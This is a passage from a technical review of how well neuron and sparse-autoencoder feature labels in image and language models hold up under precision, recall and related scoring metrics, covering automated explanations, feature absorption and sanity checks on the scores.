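If any activation above zero counts as firing, the same average for the 20 confirmed neurons ranges from 55% for neuron 43 to 86% for neuron 41, with a mean of 68%. On balanced test sets, the whole layer would therefore carry much more information about these concepts than the labelled neurons do on their own. Some of the difference would come from training, since the classifiers learned their cut-offs from labelled examples while the neurons had a fixed threshold of zero.

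High accuracy would not show that the layer represents the concept itself, because a classifier for "pillow" could, like neuron 3, succeed by recognising bedrooms. The classifier also may not rely on the neuron that carries the label. Nor would high accuracy show that the network's later layers combine the activations as the classifier does.

### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Researchers usually consider neurons in language models too mixed to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) calls this property, polysemanticity, a key barrier to understanding these models. Many researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary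 Space*, instead separate each neuron's weights into parts, without running the model on any text. They look for parts that connect strongly to a few words in the model's vocabulary and weakly to the rest, a pattern they found in neurons with a single coherent concept.

Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that single neurons are better units than this view suggests. They studied circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular output, and found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, so a comparably small number of units can account for the model's behaviour. This result does not bear on recall or precision, because a neuron can be essential to one output and still fire for many unrelated inputs.

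In his essay on what makes neurons fire, Cammarata examines Qwen3-32B, whose neurons can have positive or negative activations. He counts each sign separately as a "pole". From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates are relevant to precision because they concern whether a neuron's firings fit one description. They don't measure recall, because the audits start from a neuron's firings and not from examples of a concept that might fail to activate it.

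The 90% is not a precision rate, however. Cammarata notes that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones involve other voyages and steam engines. "Titanic" may be a precise label at a high threshold, but at a low one many of the neuron's firings would be false positives, even though it still has one main job in Cammarata's sense. When he considered only strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

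He explains the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes his account of decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali, which connected both to "pr". If he is right, the responses have a common origin but no everyday label, so a short name for the neuron could still have low precision.

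Cammarata also disputes an early example of superposition in the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2020, he and his co-authors thought that the network spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination. He reports that more than a hundred neurons in the network detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Someone who labels neurons only with the names of objects would see these responses as unrelated.

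He retrained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes, using newer design features. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than to combinations of unrelated things. If the same is true of the 64-neuron layer that Dalal and colleagues studied, most of its false positives would come from overly narrow labels. The responses of neuron 1 to roads and neuron 3 to bedrooms fit that explanation. Neuron 43, which fires for most pictures of any kind, is harder to explain this way.

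Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how much the essay changes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his view that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The definition matters for precision because a description broad enough to cover every firing cannot produce false positives. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something different when it fires with another neuron.

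According to the same article, Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In 2023, he had been able to interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. The tools and the standard of success had changed since then, so the increase does not measure a change in the neurons' precision. Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less informative, because the models also differ.

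### Predicting firings and counting active neurons

In November, Goodfire published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a language model a written description of a neuron and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This test is relevant to both precision and recall, but random text is an easy comparison, like using bathrooms to test a crosswalk neuron.

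Suppose the predictions are wrong for 5% of passages where the neuron fires and 5% of passages where it does not. Precision is then high, because 95% of the passages that activate the neuron match its description. Recall could still be low in ordinary text. If the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, 95 of those match the description, but so do 495 of the other 9,900, so the neuron fires in only 16% of the matching passages.

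Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations have the most effect on the model's predictions. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but most have either one group of related functions or one group that far outweighs the others. These results support a high threshold for labelling, since the activations it excludes have less effect on the model. The results do not give the precision or recall at that threshold.

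*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published later in November, questions how far the result extends. It applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A model's output may therefore depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, even if each has a clear meaning. These figures measure how widely the computation is distributed, not the recall or precision of any label.

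Another inneratom-ai finding does bear on precision. The model Goodfire tested is a mixture of experts, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that reached them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs. Choosing easy non-target pictures has a similar effect. It is not yet known whether sorting has this effect in the model Goodfire tested.

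### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to a language model's output. An active neuron in such a model adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

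Precision and recall both concern the inputs that make a neuron fire, so neither measures what the neuron contributes when it does. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have almost nothing else in common. Someone who labelled the neuron "Gospels" would count the password cracker as a false positive. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

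Shone and Dunlap also tested whether facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which supports the idea of a distributed code. However, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap describe, each neuron supplies a readable part of the fact, whereas no neuron in the three-neuron code for cats, chairs and bread has a clear meaning on its own.

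Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), directly tests neurons as detectors of harmful text. It selects neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. This is relevant to both recall and precision, because a useful detector has to find harmful text without flagging too much harmless text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

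## Testing written explanations of language-model neurons and features

A label for a language-model neuron is often a phrase, such as "years, specifically four-digit years". Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one, so researchers usually ask another language model to write these explanations and help score them. The score depends heavily on which texts are used for scoring. A common choice, the neuron's top-activating texts plus a few random ones, can miss errors of both precision and recall.

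### How GPT-4 explained and scored neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the three steps:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of text excerpts. They show GPT-4 the excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires for.
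2. GPT-4 then receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

A more demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Because that test takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between real and predicted activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

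Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of text may contain no firings. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated "top-and-random" scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they cover most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". That behavior excludes weaker activations, where the image classifiers in earlier sections made most of their errors.

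Bills and colleagues also looked for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. In one layer, the average top-and-random score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for the combinations. But they had adjusted the weights to raise this score, so the increase does not show that the combinations have higher precision or recall.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found a similar problem in BERT, an earlier language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They recorded activations in its last layer for 624,712 sentences from four collections, then compared the sentences from each collection that activated a given neuron most. The table describes the examples they print for neuron 221.

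| Collection | Sentences | What the top examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

A researcher who saw only the Quora questions might label the neuron "meanings of songs". All three printed Quora examples fit that label, but none of the examples from the other collections do.

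Neuron 221 was not unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also had two people look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both people found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a single neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random weighted combination of neurons, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself has a special role.

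The researchers attribute the illusion partly to BERT representing similar sentences with similar patterns of activity. As a result, the ten sentences that score highest on almost any measure of that activity tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers a narrow range of possible sentences. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a high enough threshold would remove one of the two patterns.

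### Testing 300 explanations for both errors

The first strict two-sided test of the GPT-4 explanations came from Huang and colleagues. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and prepared two sets of sentences for each:

- **Concept sentences** test for misses. GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each.
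- **Firing sentences** test for false positives. The researchers searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the explanation.

They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

Even for explanations in the top 0.6% by score, the average recall of 0.64 means that the neuron failed to fire for more than a third of the concept sentences. Average precision was only 0.50. Huang and colleagues combined the two rates into an F1 score, which is low if either rate is low:

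F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.56. When the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, it was 0.00, so the explanations do contain real information.

The precision formula that Huang and colleagues print pools the neuron's firings on both sets of sentences, so the result depends on the size of each set, and the reported 0.50 does not estimate precision on ordinary text. With 20 concept sentences and a recall of 0.64, about 13 would activate the neuron, and a precision of 0.50 would mean about 13 firings on other sentences. If the researchers had collected twice as many false positives, precision would have been about 0.33 for the same neuron.

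Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, so a higher GPT-4 score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. But all 300 had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker over such a narrow range. The result therefore does not show whether an explanation that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.2.

### What the neurons missed and what else they fired for

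Surprisingly, a neuron labelled "color-related words" did not fire for "magenta", and one labelled as firing for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists did not fire for "Stephen Hawking". Recall was higher for explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling (0.78), than for other explanations (0.62).

Most of the false positives formed coherent concepts unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons. Others suggested a better label. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one word, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and found that the neuron responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones. "The size of a change" might therefore be a more precise label. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with false positives by hand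 and found that at least six involved opposites like these.

The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not fire for some days without "on" before them. It may respond to certain kinds of words after "on", including days, which would help to explain both errors.

Someone has to decide which inputs a written explanation covers, which is usually harder than for a one-word label. One of GPT-4's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires for every period and nothing else, its recall is perfect if the explanation is taken to cover only periods, but lower if it is taken to include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly unclear.

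Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between inputs to test whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's output. The tasks included naming a country's capital and choosing the right verb tense. On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones.

### How a top-and-random score can miss an error

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a poor explanation can get a perfect score. The explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only for "2000". In a test with equal numbers of both years, recall is 50%.

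The GPT-4 score uses ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. All five top texts contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The error can appear only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contains "2001", the probability of that is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the explanation has about a 99.5% chance of getting a perfect score, even though the neuron misses half of its supposed concept.

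The same is true of some false positives. Suppose the neuron also fires weakly for "pizza". The top texts would still all contain "2000", and the five random texts would rarely mention pizza. A false positive is likely to affect the score only if it is common or among the neuron's strongest activations. Failures of recall are even less likely to affect the score, because a text on which the neuron fails to fire can never be among its top activations. In a more general test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that top-and-random correlation often fails to penalise labels that are too broad.

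### Probes on one to sixteen neurons

If a concept is spread over several neurons, a group of them should match an explanation better than one neuron does. For each explanation, Huang and colleagues selected the neurons whose own explanations were most similar to it. They then trained a linear probe (a weighted sum with a cut-off) on these neurons, much as Dalal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a whole layer. For comparison, they also trained probes on random neurons from the same layer.

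| Neurons read | F1, neurons chosen by explanation | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

With one neuron, a probe can only move the threshold or reverse its direction, so the increase in F1 from 0.56 to 0.60 comes from choosing a better threshold. Adding 15 similar neurons raises F1 to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reaches 0.69. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference shrinks because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones.

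The results support reading neurons in groups, but they provide little evidence that the explanations are a good way to choose a large group. They also do not show that 16 random neurons represent the concept well. If half of the test sentences showed the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is almost the same as the random group's F1. The two sets of sentences also came from different sources, so a trained probe could have learned to recognise differences in style.

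### Features that miss much of their concept

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activity from learned features, each with its own pattern across the neurons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

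A feature can have low recall even when its top examples fit its label. In July 2024, Anthropic researchers Turner, Jermyn and Batson re-examined four features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. They used passages rated 9 or 10 as target inputs and counted a feature as firing if it was active on at least one token in the passage.

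The Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned too rarely to be tested. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire in most of their target passages. For example, the brain-sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10 for relevance.

By recall, these features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10% of all features for their concepts, so they were not unusually poor. The features with the highest recall were sometimes less precise. For brain sciences, the one with the highest recall seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they concerned the brain. Other features filled some of the gaps, including one that fires close to the word "brain", often where the original feature is inactive. A label like "brain sciences" may therefore describe a family of features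 better than any one of them.

### Measuring recall without a label

Misses like these have two possible causes. The label may be broader than what the feature detects, or the feature may skip some inputs that look just like those it fires for. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second cause by leaving out the label:

1. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature, including ten of its strongest.
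2. They show these texts to GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the feature, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They calculate the share of the new texts that activate the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of these fired on at most a fifth.

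Ten texts give only a rough estimate. A feature that fires for 70% of such texts in the long run would still score 50% or less in about 15% of tests, so some of the 82 may be better than their scores suggest. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23, because the same feature would score 20% or less in only about one test in 600.

The new texts were also good imitations. Annotators who weren't told which texts were which compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the activating texts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

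Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages are much higher than Anthropic's results might suggest, but Tian and colleagues tested only texts that closely resemble those known to activate a feature, whereas Anthropic tested everything that a broad label covers. A feature for one narrow kind of writing about the brain could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

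The averages also leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. For the largest autoencoders, this removed 79% of the features.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified one reason why features miss some examples of a concept. They studied features that detect a word's first letter, because the correct answer is unambiguous. One feature in Gemma 2 2B appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired for most words beginning with S but not for "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead.

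The "short" feature indicated the first letter in place of the general feature. Its pattern contained a small component in the "starts with S" direction, and the feature fired strongly enough to make up for the component's size. When the researchers removed this component, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the letter. They call this absorption because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one.

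The penalty on active features causes this. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true. Suppose each concept has a pattern of length 1, the two patterns are at right angles, and the penalty is the sum of the activations. Using two separate features for "short" gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that combines both patterns can reproduce the same activity with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces its penalty, with no loss of accuracy, by switching off "starts with S" whenever the "short" feature is active.

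Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. A general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a feature for the general concept that fired only when the specific one was absent. The feature's precision was perfect, but it missed 5 of every 25 cases of the general concept, so its recall was 80%. This did not happen when the concepts occurred independently.

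In real models, the researchers counted a case as absorption if it met all of these conditions:

- A linear probe on the model's activity recognises the first letter correctly, but all of the main features for that letter are silent.
- Of all the features, one other feature has the largest effect on the model's answer, by a clear margin.
- That feature's pattern points at least slightly in the direction that the probe uses.

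The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature misses three of ten cases and other features cover all three, so the absorption rate is 30%. The autoencoder still has the information, but someone who watches only the main feature will miss it.

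Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and think their measure underestimates it because it excludes absorption spread across several features. Autoencoders that allow few active features per token tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allow many tended to do the reverse. No autoencoder matched the linear probe's F1. Absorption was more common in larger autoencoders, which may partly explain the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured.

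*Tree SAE* (2026), which trains features in a hierarchy, uses the same measure of absorption. Small differences in such scores may be noise, however. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, and found that the others were also noisy when he repeated them on the same autoencoder.

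*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something different. If a text involves several fruits, an autoencoder might represent them with one shared "fruit" feature instead of separate features for apples, bananas and pears. With *k* fruits active, the shared feature saves the penalty on *k* − 1 features but loses the detail that distinguishes the fruits. If *α* is the size of that detail for each fruit, the shared feature becomes cheaper once the penalty per active feature exceeds:

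*λ* = *α*²*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

This form of absorption would cause the opposite error to that of the "starts with S" feature, which keeps its precision but loses recall. A feature labelled "apple" that had become a general fruit feature would fire for pears, which would lower its precision.

### Using closely related texts as negatives

Many recent studies, including Goodfire's test of neurons, replace simulation with detection scoring, in which a language model uses an explanation to predict whether a feature fires in a text. Researchers often choose the negative examples, texts in which the feature does not fire, at random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, uses ten random negative sentences per feature.

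Random negatives rarely expose an explanation that is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires for "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is "stop", the feature has perfect precision but low recall, since it misses every other use of the word. Ten random sentences will usually not contain "stop", so the language model correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on all of them. A sentence such as "The bus will stop here" would reveal the problem, because the model would wrongly predict that the feature fires.

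The image studies and detection scoring both use closely related, or "hard", negatives, but they test for opposite errors. In the image studies, negatives are pictures that lack the concept, and hard ones help to reveal false positives, while in detection scoring they are texts that do not activate the feature, and hard ones help to reveal misses.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, so they search for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same idea with people, who read an explanation and choose which of two similar texts activates the feature. The activating text in each pair is one of the feature's strong examples, so this test does not cover weak activations.

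*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a wider range of texts for each feature: up to 50 that activate it, taken from all levels of activation, 50 random texts that don't activate it, and up to 50 harder negatives, in which a similar feature fires instead. Two language models explain the features and test each other's explanations. Comparing the results for random and harder negatives can show whether an explanation identifies the feature or only its general topic.

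A study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, shows why the choice of non-activating example matters. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) showed Claude four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Claude was right in 34.3% of trials, while a simple rule that compared only the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, was right in 36.3%. Claude may therefore have been recognising the amino acid rather than its biological setting, so Jedryszek and Crook recommend using odd ones out that contain the same amino acid.

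One of their features fires for the amino acid histidine when it is part of a short sequence called the HRD motif. Within proteins that contain the motif, the feature fired only for the motif's histidine, but it detected 9 of the 23 motifs in the collection, a recall of 39%. If the label were "histidine", recall would be no higher than 18%, even at a lower threshold.

Researchers can also use closely related texts to test whether an explanation distinguishes one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. The experts' notes show that some of these features respond mainly in particular settings, such as algebra or scientific writing. For those features, "plural nouns" may have high precision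 but would have low recall.

McCann proposes a discrimination score for such cases. It measures how often a language model can use the explanation to tell texts that activate one feature but not a similar one from texts that do the reverse. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet tried the score with a language model as judge. A low score would not prove the label is wrong, because features in different layers can detect the same thing.

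## Scores that count both kinds of error

Recall alone misses labels that are too narrow, and precision alone misses labels that are too broad, as the pets neuron showed. Researchers have proposed many single scores for judging labels, but most of them reliably detect only one of these errors.

### The formulas on one set of counts

In the first section's example, a neuron labelled "dog" fires for 90 of 100 dog photographs and for 180 of 900 others. That gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 misses (FN), 180 false positives (FP) and 720 true negatives (TN). The F1 score, which Huang and colleagues used, can be written in terms of these counts:

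F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 ÷ 370 = 0.49

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the photographs that show a dog and make the neuron fire by those that do at least one of the two:

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN) = 90 ÷ 280 = 0.32

F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank labels in the same order. Neither uses the true negatives.

Correlation compares the neuron's activation *a* with the concept value *c*, which is 1 for a dog photograph and 0 for any other:

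correlation = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*c* − mean of *c*) ÷ (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *c*)

If *a* is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, the result here is 0.47. Researchers usually keep the full activations, so they need no threshold. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means.

The last two scores cover every threshold. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 50 dog photographs and 10 others. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a random dog photograph activates the neuron more than a random other photograph, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.895. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area adds up each gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that threshold:

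area = 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.56

The final term comes from lowering the threshold until every photograph counts as a firing.

The table shows what happens if the collection has ten times as many photographs without a dog and the neuron's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

| Score | 100 dogs, 900 others | 100 dogs, 9,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.05 |
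| Correlation (fires or not) | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) ÷ all | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ROC area | 0.895 | 0.895 |

The first four scores fall because false positives rise from 180 to 1,800, while accuracy and the ROC area hardly change. The first four can therefore be compared only between collections with similar base rates.

F1 also has a baseline that depends on the base rate. A neuron that fires for everything scores 0.18 if one input in ten shows the concept and 0.67 if half do. On the pictures that Dalal and colleagues set aside, neuron 43, "central_reservation", has an estimated F1 of 0.12, and a neuron that always fired would score 0.11. Neuron 1, "cross_walk", scores about 0.30. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the correlations are about 0.08 for neuron 43 and 0.33 for neuron 1. Both labels passed the 80% rule and the significance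 test.

### Intersection over union on pixels

Network Dissection, whose bus-detector labels Gale and colleagues tested, applies IoU to pixels instead of whole images. It uses a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels of each object or material. The method stretches a unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, treats the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations as active, and compares the active pixels with the marked ones across the collection. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

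An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the active area and the marked area are the same size, only 7.7% of each must overlap to reach it, so precision and recall over pixels would both be 7.7%. The 0.5% rule partly explains why the threshold is so low. If sky covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit whose active pixels are all sky can reach an IoU of only 0.10. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels.

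### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for the scores themselves. Each starts with the correct label for a neuron and makes it worse:

- **Missing labels.** They mark a random half of the target inputs as non-target. The label is now too narrow, as if "dog" had become the name of only some dogs.
- **Extra labels.** They mark random non-target inputs as targets until the number of targets has doubled. The label is now too broad.

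A sound score should fall both times. To pass, it had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. The tests covered real units in eight settings, including image classifiers and GPT-2 models, and simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

The table gives the results for all 18 scores on real units, with precision and recall translated into the terms used here. Three scores appear in two versions. "Firing predicts concept" treats the neuron as a detector, as in the formulas above, and "concept predicts firing" does the reverse. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts.

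| Score | Share of neurons where it falls: label too narrow | Label too broad | Known-concept test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Precision-recall area, concept predicts firing | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision-recall area, firing predicts concept | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
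| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept predicts firing | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| ROC area, concept predicts firing | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random inputs | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy, firing predicts concept | 64% | 100% | 0.81 |
| ROC area, firing predicts concept | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
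| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

The first five scores pass, and the next two are borderline. The detector version of the precision-recall area fails only on simulated neurons whose concept appears in half of the inputs, and the mutual-information score passes or fails depending on its settings.

Making a label too broad never lowers precision, because every firing that was on a target input is still on one. Removing half of the targets at random leaves recall the same on average, so recall falls for about half of the neurons by chance.

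Adding random labels broadens a concept artificially, since a real broader label for "poodle" would be "dog", not poodles plus random photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with real broader and narrower classes. The same five scores passed, but some of the failing scores did better. For example, the "concept predicts firing" version of balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons when a real broader class replaced the label, compared with 0% when random labels were added.

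Two details weaken the case for F1 and IoU. For the hidden neurons in two of the eight settings, nobody knows the correct label, so the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which favours those two scores. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons when the label became too narrow, while correlation fell for 99%.

### Why accuracy and the ROC area fail on rare concepts

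Suppose a neuron fires for all 10 dog photographs in a collection of 10,000 and for nothing else. Someone labels it "poodle", which fits five of the 10. Half of its firings are false positives under that label, but they are only 5 of the 9,995 photographs that don't show a poodle.

| Score | Label "dog" | Label "poodle" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 |
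| ROC area | 1 | 0.99975 |

Halving the targets of a perfect label lowers F1 by a third of a point and IoU by half a point, whatever the base rate *b*. It lowers accuracy by *b* ÷ 2 and the ROC area by *b* ÷ (2(2 − *b*)), and both reductions approach zero as the concept becomes rarer. Balanced accuracy falls by the same amount as the ROC area here because the neuron has only two activation levels.

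Accuracy and the ROC area still fall, so whether they count as failing depends partly on the minimum drop required. In one setting, when the minimum was reduced from 0.001 to 0.0001, the ROC area detected a too-narrow label for 78% of neurons instead of 21%. But noise in a real measurement can easily hide differences this small, and a still rarer concept would make them even smaller.

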